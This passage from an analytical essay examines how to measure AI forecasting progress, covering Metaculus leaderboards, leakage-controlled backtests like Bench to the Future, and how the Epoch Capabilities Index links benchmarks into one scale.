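| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, high effort | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.1, standard effort | −3.9 | 0.1 |

Most of these leads agree to within about a point and a half, which is reassuring given the wide intervals in a single season. But the agreement isn't evidence for or against ageing, because ageing affects both columns in the same way.

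The leaderboard's top model, Claude Opus 4.5 with high reasoning effort, is a more worrying case. It scored 19.5 points, 5.9 more than o3. Metaculus also ran it in Spring 2026, but it was not among the top twelve in-house bots, which all averaged at least 5.9 points. It may have missed many questions that season, the two sets of questions may have suited it differently, or it may have been lucky on the questions that count for the leaderboard.

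Luck can distort the trend because Metaculus fits the line only to frontier models, the ones that set a new best score. A model is more likely to qualify if its score is too high by chance. This effect grows with the number of models tested, and Metaculus ran about six times as many in-house bots in Spring 2026 as in early 2025. Some of the extra bots only tested search tools or settings, but there were probably still more chances for a lucky record. Fitting the trend to models chosen in advance, such as each company's main release, would avoid this problem.

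### The human reference line

The leaderboard chart also has lines for the Pros and for the Community Prediction, which combines the forecasts of Metaculus users. Metaculus calculates these lines from all the questions that both people and bots have answered since its first AI model began forecasting. They are running averages and can move as more questions resolve.

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the Pro line at 36, about 16 points above the best model in the June snapshot. In Spring, the Pros had beaten the bot team by only 1.25 points. The gaps differ mainly because the bot team combined ten of the tournament's best systems, while the chart shows individual models with a simple prompt. In Fall 2025, the top five bots with more elaborate tools beat their simple equivalents by 5 to 11 points per question.

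Astral Codex Ten tried to allow for this by adding nine months of progress to the model trend, and estimated that the best AI systems had reached about 31 points. If they improved by 0.9 points a month, they would catch up with the Pros in about six months. The calculation assumes that better tools still help as much as they did in Fall 2025, and some forecasters told Astral Codex Ten that this estimate of their benefit was too low.

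The Pro line also reflects old results. Pros answered about 100 shared questions in each of the five seasons up to Spring 2026, and four of those seasons ended by mid-2025. If the Pros have improved since, the line could understate their current skill. Metaculus could show any such improvement by publishing a separate Pro score for each season alongside the running average.

Metaculus projected from the same chart that a model with a simple prompt would pass the Pros around June 2027. A gap of 16.5 points takes about 18 months to close at 0.9 points a month, but nearly 24 at 0.7. Even a modest ageing effect could therefore delay the projected date by about five months.

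### A fixed weather model

Weather forecasters have a similar problem, because the weather is easier to predict in some years than in others. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) regularly upgrades the model behind its daily forecasts. If the forecasts are better the following winter, the upgrade may have helped, or the weather may have been more predictable.

ECMWF therefore compares its operational forecasts with those of a fixed system on the same days. The fixed system comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a 2016 version of the centre's model. The fixed system has a coarser grid than the operational model, so its forecasts are usually worse, but this doesn't matter for measuring change as long as the system stays the same.

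One common measure is how many days ahead a forecast remains useful. Forecasters compare the predicted and actual departures from normal in the large-scale pressure pattern about five kilometres up, and find the day on which the correlation between them drops to 80%. This invented example shows how the comparison works:

| Winter | Operational model | Fixed model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.2 days | 6.5 days | 0.7 days |
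| Second | 7.0 days | 6.1 days | 0.9 days |

The operational forecasts got worse by 0.2 days, but the fixed model's forecasts got worse by 0.4 days, so the second winter was harder to predict. Relative to the fixed model, the operational model improved by 0.2 days. As with the bots, this assumes that a harder winter worsens both models' forecasts equally.

A physical weather model ages much less than a language model because the laws that govern air, heat and water don't change. It also starts every forecast from new observations of the atmosphere. A language model gets recent news through its search tool, but it still interprets that news with knowledge from its training, some of which will be out of date.

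The fixed weather model isn't a perfect reference, because the observations fed into it change. If a new satellite improves the starting conditions for both the fixed model and the newer one, subtracting one score from the other removes the shared benefit. The difference then measures progress in the forecasting system, but understates how much the public forecasts have improved. If only the newer model can use the satellite's data, the difference includes the benefit. Retiring an old satellite could make the fixed model worse, just as losing a news source could make a bot worse.

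Weather forecasters can also replace an old reference more easily. Before ERA5, ECMWF used ERA-Interim, which was based on a 2006 version of its model. ERA5 and ERA-Interim cover many of the same years, so researchers can compare them on thousands of past days. A physical model can forecast those days fairly because its equations don't contain what the weather did next. A language model's training data may include what happened, so testing it on past events requires much more care.

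## Backtests that give new systems old questions

In a backtest, an evaluator gives a forecasting system questions that have already resolved and withholds everything published after a chosen date. The evaluator can save the questions and documents, run next year's system on the same set, and score it the same day. Neither the difficulty of the questions nor the luck of their outcomes changes between runs. Easier questions therefore couldn't explain a better score, provided the new system knows no more about the outcomes than the old one did.

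### How Bench to the Future works

The company FutureSearch has built three such sets. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) introduced the first in *Bench to the Future*. It had 299 questions, each with tens of thousands of saved web pages. They saved the pages when they created the questions, so the copies can't contain the outcomes. The second, BTF-2, has 1,417 questions. The third, BTF-3, had 1,907 questions in the summer of 2026 and 2,386 by December.

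An AI agent taking the test starts at a simulated present, which for BTF-2 is October 2025. It searches with a tool called RetroSearch that returns only saved pages, reads some of them, and gives a probability. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that each BTF-2 question has about 10,100 saved pages, of which a typical agent reads between 5 and 20 in full. According to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), a leading model costs about $1 per question to test, or $2,000 for a full run, and the results arrive within hours. A live tournament takes months, and nobody can rerun it with a different prompt.

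BTF-2 uses most of the 1,499 questions that AI agents wrote and resolved for the January 2026 study by Bosse and colleagues. Separate agents rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and ease of resolution, and only drafts with the top rating on all three were kept. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and accepted about three-quarters, rating 17% trivial and 8% flawed. From a hand-checked sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

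FutureSearch has a clear commercial interest in the BTF-3 results, because its own forecasting system, which it offers as a product, leads the ranking. Liptay and colleagues, who all work there, nevertheless declare no competing interests. The company also writes the questions, runs the competing models and publishes the results, but it has released the BTF-3 dataset, which lets outsiders check some of the work. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page republishes the results without FutureSearch's system, because that system combines several agent runs and isn't a single model.

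### The gain from pairing

When two systems answer the same questions, the evaluator can average the differences between their scores, which removes the difficulty they share, as in Metaculus's head-to-head scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of each system's scores across questions, ρ the correlation between the two systems' scores, and n the number of questions each answers. Then

standard error with different questions = σ × √(2/n)

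standard error with the same questions = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n).

With σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.9 and n = 1,900, the standard error is 0.0065 if the systems answer different questions and 0.0021 if they answer the same ones. A true difference of 0.01 is about one and a half standard errors in the first case and nearly five in the second. Each system would have to answer 19,000 questions to get the smaller error without shared questions. A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for similar systems. FutureSearch found 0.91 between two agents that used the same model with different software around it.

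These are some of the BTF-3 results in FutureSearch (2026). The pooled score combines the Brier score on yes/no questions with a similar score on numeric ones, and lower is better.

| System | Pooled score | 95% interval | Paired difference from the FutureSearch system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's system | 0.116 | 0.109 to 0.123 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.120 | 0.113 to 0.128 | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.125 to 0.139 | 0.016 |
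| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 0.135 | 0.129 to 0.141 | 0.019 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.149 | 0.143 to 0.155 | 0.033 |

The intervals for the top two systems overlap almost completely, yet the paired difference of 0.005 is statistically significant (p < 0.001). This can happen because each interval mostly reflects which questions are in the set and how they turned out, and both systems answered the same questions. In an earlier version of the table, the company's system led Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010, with an interval of about ±0.003, on 1,810 shared questions. An advantage of 0.01 is small but useful. Liptay and colleagues equate it to being ten percentage points better on every question, or fifty points better on one question in 25.

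The January 2026 study shows the same effect. Bosse and colleagues report these Brier scores on the full set:

| Model | Brier score | 95% interval | Model that did the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.123 to 0.146 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
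| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 overlap, but Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 random resamples of the questions. Google released Gemini 3 Pro after the research stage had ended. The researchers could still test it because they had saved GPT-5's research and gave each model the research date as the current date. Both models worked from the same evidence, so the gap of 0.015 between them reflects how they used it. The gap of 0.045 between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also includes the difference between two sets of research.

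Liptay and colleagues later gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same research and prompt. It scored 0.129 on the 1,417 questions of BTF-2, compared with 0.138 for Gemini 3 Pro. This measures progress between the two versions directly, with no adjustment for difficulty. The improvement of 0.009 is more than half a year's progress at the ForecastBench rate of 0.016 a year, but its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.016, or from about six weeks' progress to a full year's.

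A paired difference still depends on what the evaluator keeps fixed. When agents did their own research on BTF-2, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro with a score of 0.131 against 0.143 (lower is better). When both used the saved research with a simple prompt, Gemini won with 0.141 against 0.153. A test with fixed research would therefore miss progress in finding information. The software around a model can also change its score. FutureSearch found that GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 on BTF-3 when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software, which is as much as Gemini gained between versions. The equivalent change made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort.

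### Later information in search results

Many backtests let agents search the live web with a date filter. Paleka and colleagues warn that these filters are unreliable, because websites update old pages, show new headlines beside old articles, and sometimes give the wrong publication date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often later information gets past the filter. The researchers ran date-limited searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions and had a language model check the 38,879 pages Google returned. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. One page about North Korean missile tests dated from 2017, but its publisher had kept adding launches until 2023.

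The leaks made forecasts much more accurate. On 93 yes/no questions from 2025, the model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than always answering 50%. With only the pages that contained major later information or revealed the answer, it scored 0.108. El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which at least one page gave away the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

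Leaks can create a false trend when newer systems search more thoroughly. Suppose two equally good systems each score 0.14 on questions where they find no leak and 0.02 where they find one. If the old system finds leaks on 10% of questions and the new one on 20%, the old system averages 0.128 and the new one 0.116. The difference looks like nine months of progress at the ForecastBench rate. Pairing doesn't help, because the leaks affect the two systems differently.

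A question set may also leak more as it ages. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 but only 27% for questions from 2025, presumably because websites had more time to update the older pages. If an evaluator runs an old system today and a new one in two years on the same questions with live search, the new one will probably see more leaks.

Some researchers filter the pages before the agent sees them. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to remove pages that postdated the question or revealed the answer. On 61 questions, five models scored 48 to 69 out of 100 without the filter and 23 to 35 with it. The filter is given the correct answer, so it can also remove legitimate predictions that turned out to be right. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on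 Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) avoids this problem with a reviewer that checks only whether the text was public by the forecast date, without being shown the question or answer. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

FutureSearch's saved pages solve the problem of updates, but the order of the search results can still leak information. For each query, RetroSearch runs a live Google search and then drops the pages it hasn't saved, so pages that became important because of later events can appear near the top. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, the city's virology institute appears prominently in a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018. The test also isn't completely fixed, because live rankings change and an agent tested next year may get different pages for the same query. Wang and colleagues rank their saved news articles using only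 text from before the forecast date, which gives the same results every time.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

Using only questions that have already resolved can also reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows in 2025 that the question has resolved can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of one published question set had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. BTF-2 largely meets this condition, because its questions date from before the outcomes and had deadlines no later than 31 December 2025.

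Writing questions from later news reports causes a different bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes/no questions in one such set. The questions were often oddly specific, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) also uses questions written from news reports, but the answers are open-ended. Its 330 questions come from Al Jazeera articles and resolved between January and March 2026. The simulation replays those months one day at a time. Agents can search a growing archive of news, see how earlier questions resolved, and revise their forecasts. For each question, they can name up to five possible outcomes and assign each a probability.

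GPT-5.5 did best, but its top answer was correct only 25% of the time. Several other models scored below 0, the score for not answering. For example, an agent that puts 60% on a wrong answer and nothing on the right one scores 1 − (0.6² + 1²) = −0.36. The software again made a large difference, since the open-weight models that Goel and colleagues tested had negative scores in the software recommended for them and positive scores in a version built for the task.

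DeepSeek V4 Pro lost points in FutureSim by often predicting that nothing would happen, for example "no new appointment". That is often a sensible forecast in real life, but probably a poor one when the question comes from an article about something that did happen. A newer model could score higher by learning this pattern, without getting better at forecasting.

### Outcomes that move together

One event, such as an election, can settle many questions at once, as the first section explained, and this makes the uncertainty in a paired comparison larger than it seems. FutureSearch calculates its intervals by resampling individual questions, which treats them as independent. Suppose 1,900 questions fall into groups of five on related events, and the differences between two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and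 an interval of ±0.003 should be about ±0.0045. The company's lead of 0.010 over Claude Opus 4.8 would still exceed this wider margin, but smaller leads might not.

Questions in a test can also tend to resolve the same way. In the January 2026 study, 29% of the questions resolved yes, but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. A new model could have scored better just by giving lower probabilities to everything. On BTF-3, most of Claude Opus 5's largest wins were correct predictions that something would not happen by a deadline. FutureSearch interprets these wins as a sign of good research, which may be right, but a general habit of doubting deadlines would also produce them. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems on several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each. If the new model does better in all of them, its advantage is less likely to come from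 a habit that happened to suit one period.

### Models that already know the answers

Even with perfect control of the search results, a model may remember the outcomes from its training. Each new model trains on more recent data, so events that were in the future for last year's models can appear in this year's training data, as Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindcast*. Liptay and colleagues soon had this problem with BTF-2, whose questions date from October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after that October, and the main comparison includes only models with cutoffs before that month.

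Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions to see whether this instruction made them forecast old questions as they would new ones. Metaculus cites the paper's main result as a 52% gap in Brier scores between pretended and real ignorance. In finance, *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that systems usually scored better on events from before their knowledge cutoff than on later ones. Memory may not explain the whole gap in comparisons like these, because the earlier and later questions may not be equally hard.

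The number of usable questions therefore shrinks with every release. Suppose a set has 200 questions from each month of 2026, or 2,400 in total. A model with a training cutoff at the end of March can be tested on 1,800, one with a cutoff at the end of September on 600, and one whose training data cover the whole year on none. If the difference between two models' scores on each question has a standard deviation of 0.09, the standard error of a paired comparison rises from 0.0021 with 1,800 questions to 0.0037 with 600.

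The evaluator then needs a new set, and scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. FutureSearch's best system scored 0.119 on BTF-2 and 0.116 on BTF-3, but this doesn't show improvement, because the questions and the scoring differ. None of the single models in the BTF-2 ranking appears in the BTF-3 ranking that FutureSearch published for June to August 2026, so no unchanged system links the two sets. Running Claude Opus 4.6 on BTF-3 would provide a link, and would cost about $1,300 at the $0.55 per question it cost on BTF-2.

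But older models, like the unchanged bots in the previous section, know less about the period that new questions cover. BTF-3 has this problem within a single question set. Its questions date from late April and May 2026. FutureSearch estimates that GLM-5.3's knowledge ends around July 2025, while Claude Opus 5's stated cutoff is May 2026. Some of the 0.029 gap between them may come from Opus 5's more recent knowledge.

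FutureSearch checked whether Claude Opus 5 had memorised outcomes. The model failed all five test questions about hard-to-guess events in May 2026, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby. Its advantage over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of them. These checks make memorisation an unlikely explanation for its score, but FutureSearch acknowledges that the model may still have benefited from knowing more about events that spring.

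Another check is to run each model without search. Wang and colleagues did this with 287 questions set on 1 July 2026. The best model scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, so none of the models seemed to know many outcomes. Their software can generate new questions for any past date covered by their news archive. This solves the shortage of usable questions, but tracking progress still requires running some of the old models on each new batch.

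### Do backtest results hold up on live questions?

Wildman and colleagues report that forecasts made with saved pages performed about as well as live forecasts made with the internet. Chai and colleagues found that backtest scores with their filter correlated strongly with live scores on FutureX, a benchmark of upcoming events, although the backtest had only 61 questions. Liu and colleagues found that stricter control of search results brought backtest scores in finance closer to live ones. This evidence supports using well-controlled backtests to rank systems. It is weaker support for using them to measure a trend, which requires that a 0.01 improvement in a backtest mean a 0.01 improvement on live questions.

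Repeated testing on the same questions can make improvements look larger than they are. Suppose a company tests 50 changes that have no real effect, and each measured difference has an independent standard error of 0.0015. The best of them will look like an improvement of about 0.003. Adopting several such changes would gradually lower the backtest score without improving the system's forecasts. FutureSearch acknowledges this risk and treats live tournaments as the final test. By December its bot was second of 284 in Metaculus's Summer tournament and 32nd of 588 entries on ForecastBench. These results show that the bot also forecasts well outside the backtest, but they don't show how much each change contributed.

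A company could test this by entering an old and a new version of its bot in the same live tournament and comparing the gap between their scores with the gap in the backtest. With 300 shared questions and a standard deviation of 0.09 for the per-question score differences, the live gap would have a standard error of about 0.005. An improvement of 0.01 would be only about two standard errors, so a precise check would take several seasons.

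In its May 2026 synthesis, Metaculus said it did not accept backtests as conclusive evidence that AI had matched superforecasters. In one of its examples, Long Phan and colleagues claimed superhuman forecasting based on a backtest of 177 old Metaculus questions. Their system's Brier score was 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Without statistical recalibration, however, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The researchers did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts. An informal test on other questions failed to reproduce the result, and the system's searches may have returned information from after the forecast dates.

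Metaculus found the evidence for AIA Forecaster stronger but still insufficient. In a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds, the system scored 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If an agent sees 50 results for a question and leaks occur independently, it has a 56% chance of seeing at least one. If a useful leak improves the score on a question by 0.12, leaks on 2.5% of the questions would account for the entire 0.003 lead. The developers also ran a live test, but it had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices, not with superforecasters.

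Metaculus still recommends backtests with strict cutoffs for developing bots, because several systems built this way have also done well on live questions. A developer choosing between two prompts can tolerate a leak that helps both equally. But when an AI is compared with superforecasters who made their forecasts before the outcomes were known, any leak helps only the AI.

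## Linking whole benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Unlike forecasting questions, tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge don't expire, so evaluators can give identical questions to a model from 2023 and one from 2026. But Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the leading models all score near the maximum. Evaluators then move to harder benchmarks, on which the older models would have scored close to zero, so no single test can distinguish the models of 2023 from one another and also do so for those of 2026.

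The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats an exam question. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, from old tests of common sense to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It reports scores for 264 models, most of which have been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

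### A curve for each benchmark

Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score, between 0 and 1, as

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

This is the formula from the Good Judgment section, with a benchmark score in place of the chance of a correct answer. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

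Epoch AI's example uses WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI 0.21. GPT-5 has a capability of 150, which is 4.6 points above the difficulty. On WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI it is 0.97, which gives 72%. The same calculation for other models gives:

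| Model | Capability | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates the first two models very well but barely separates the last two, so the index needs new benchmarks to measure the latest models.

Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark connect the two. Suppose an old model scores 50% on benchmark A, a middle one scores 90% on A and 20% on B, and a new one scores 70% on B. If both slopes are 0.1, the middle model is ln(0.9/0.1)/0.1 = 22 points above the old one. The new model is another 22 points above the middle one, so it leads the old model by 44 points even though the two have no benchmark in common. If B's slope is instead 0.2, the same scores on B mean a gap of only 11 points, and the total lead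 falls to 33. An error in a slope can change the estimated progress without changing the order of the models.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as in other IRT models. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between these models, which were released about 14 months apart. The two fixed models have no margin of error, and models close to them tend to have small ones, because the intervals measure uncertainty relative to those two. In September 2026, the 90% interval was 148.5 to 150.8 for GPT-5.1 and 86 to 103 for LLaMA-7B, an early model with a score of 96.

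### The trend up to November 2026

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. These rates have no meaning by themselves, since a different choice of fixed values would change both, but their ratio would stay the same. The evidence for an acceleration therefore depends on the benchmarks and the shape of the curve that links them, but not on the fixed values.

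Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to record-setting models up to June, predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range. If the old trend still held, about one new record in twenty would score higher, so the result is some evidence of faster progress but doesn't establish it. Bogaart and colleagues also call it just one data point. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* mentions that a second model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was at the top of the index by 17 November, which makes it somewhat less likely that Fable 5.2's score was luck.

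Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian model that month, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. Users can now see the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. The switch changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. That is only a month of progress at the recent rate, but comparisons of Fable 5.2 with the September trend line should allow for it.

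### Sensitivity to the choice of benchmarks

Epoch AI checks how much a model's score depends on the subject of the tests by recalculating it from one subject only. *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the main index and re-estimates the models' capabilities from, say, the mathematics tests. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better on mathematics than its other results would suggest. A general index can also leave out much of a subject. The main set contained so few cybersecurity tests that Epoch AI had to add 34 others to calculate a cybersecurity score.

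A model with few results can have a very uncertain score. In the September data, the interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ran from 140.5 to 157.8, a width equal to more than a year of progress at the frontier. A model's score can also change when nobody has retested it, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together and each new result can alter the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes.

An independent study suggests that the distances between models are much less reliable than their order. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a statistical model similar to the ECI's to estimate the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores, and found that the price of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the test material in training. The new ranking of models had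 a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, yet the estimated rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original figure. Zhu's calculation concerns prices and uses its own estimate of quality instead of the ECI, so the 0.49 does not apply directly to the 14 points a year. It does show that a nearly perfect rank correlation is not enough to establish that a trend is reliable, which was also the weakness of the simulation behind ForecastBench's adjusted score.

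The Bayesian model can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. The index is also sensitive to this choice, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* within two weeks of the change. The formula suggests why, since on ARC-AGI an expected score of 99% corresponds to a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to 33 points above. A model's other results limit the effect, and Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, but the strongest models have the most scores near 100%.

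### Do forecasting scores follow the index?

Epoch AI displays ForecastBench results on its website, but ForecastBench is not among the 59 benchmarks listed for the index. Progress in forecasting therefore does not directly affect the index's trend of 14 points a year, so forecasting scores can be compared with the index as a separate measure.

No published comparison of the two seems to exist, but scores from the earlier sections allow a rough one. This table lists the September index values next to scores from Metaculus's June 2026 leaderboard, which gives each model's lead over GPT-4o when both use a simple prompt. The first three models and GPT-5.2 ran with high reasoning effort.

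| Model | ECI | Metaculus forecasting score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 16.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 146.9 | 14.9 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 13.4 |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 129 | 0 |

The correlation across all seven models is 0.88, but it depends mostly on GPT-4o. Among the six newer models it is only 0.29. GPT-5.2 has the highest general score of the seven but forecasts slightly worse than o3, whose general score is six points lower. Seven models are far too few for a firm estimate, and the Metaculus scores have wide margins of error. Still, the pattern is consistent with general capability mattering a good deal over several years and other factors deciding the order among models of the same generation.

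FutureSearch's backtests are consistent with this. When Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini forecast from the same saved research, they ranked in the order of their index scores (153, 150 and 146). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same index score (155.0 and 154.6), but Claude's Brier score was better by 0.012 when the models did their own research and worse by 0.012 when they used saved research, a reversal that a single capability number can't represent.

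An analyst who used the index as a substitute for forecasting scores could therefore miss a change that affected only forecasting. Adding ForecastBench to the index would not help much. Suppose a model has results on ten equally informative benchmarks, one of them about forecasting, and a new version improves only on that one, by the equivalent of 10 index points. Its index score would rise by about 1 point, which looks like a month of ordinary progress.

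A separate forecasting score built like the mathematics one would have a different fault, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in every subject. The two models would be 20 points apart in forecasting even if forecasting had improved half as fast as everything else. Epoch AI therefore warns against using the subject scores to compare long-term trends, although they can show a sudden jump in one subject.

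### Treating a forecasting round as a benchmark

The same model could link forecasting rounds directly by treating each round as a benchmark with its own difficulty and slope. The slope would improve on ForecastBench's additive adjustment, which assumes that a harder round worsens everyone's score by the same amount. If a round consists mostly of near-certain questions, good and mediocre forecasters may get similar scores, and a low slope would account for that. But estimating a round's slope requires several systems that differ clearly in skill and also competed in other rounds.

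Those shared systems are much easier to find for ordinary benchmarks than for forecasting rounds. If Epoch AI adds a mathematics test in 2026, it can give the test to a model from 2024 as long as someone still runs that model. A system that missed a forecasting round can only take a backtest. It is also more reasonable to assume a fixed capability in mathematics, because an old model is as good at algebra as it was on release day, while its forecasts get worse with age.

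Forecasting questions also have an advantage over fixed benchmarks, because nobody can train on the outcomes of events that haven't happened. Epoch AI acknowledges that some models can look more capable than they are when developers train on fixed benchmarks or tune their systems to them.

Forecasting also lacks a known maximum score. Epoch AI rescales benchmarks so that random guessing gives 0 and the best possible result gives 1. For example, it adjusts FrontierMath scores because an early version had errors in 43% of its easier problems. In forecasting, the best possible Brier score depends on how unpredictable the events were, which an evaluator can only guess. The same progress looks larger if the evaluator assumes the events were less predictable. Suppose two systems score 0.16 and 0.13, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.10, the systems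 have covered 60% and 80% of the possible improvement, and with a slope of 0.1 they are 10 points apart. If a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.05, they have covered 45% and 60%, and the gap is 6 points.

### Rankings from wins and failures

Chess ratings use pairwise comparisons instead. In the Elo system and the closely related Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one player beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. Epoch AI leaves benchmarks that use such ratings out of its index because their scores don't run from 0 to 1. An evaluator could rate forecasters this way by counting how often each one's forecast was closer to the outcome on questions both had answered, without using the questions' difficulty in the count.

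Such a ranking could differ greatly from one based on Brier scores because, as in the FutureEval contest, a forecaster can win more questions without being more accurate. If every event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who always says 71% beats one who always says 70% in 70% of the comparisons. This puts the first forecaster 147 Elo points ahead, despite a very slightly worse expected Brier score. Developers could climb the leaderboard by having their models exaggerate a little more than their competitors' models. Metaculus's model leaderboard also uses pairwise comparisons, but it scores them by the difference in log scores, which puts the forecaster who says 70% ahead by an average of 0.02 points per question.

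*EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines a question's difficulty by which models fail it. The stronger those models are, the harder the question is rated and the more it adds to the score of any model that solves it. Because the ratings and scores depend on each other, the researchers repeat the calculation until both settle. Across 30 models and 35,550 questions, this method ranked Qwen2-0.5B, with 20% of its answers correct, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, with 30%, because Qwen2-0.5B solved more of the hard questions.

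That is defensible for mathematics, where a correct answer to a hard problem usually takes ability. In forecasting, strong systems also fail when something unlikely happens. Suppose an event with a true chance of 5% occurs after 29 systems gave it 5% and one gave it 60%. If a forecast above 50% counts as correct, this method rates the question as very hard and credits only the system that was badly wrong about the odds. That system's expected Brier score on such questions is 0.35, compared with 0.0475 for the other 29.
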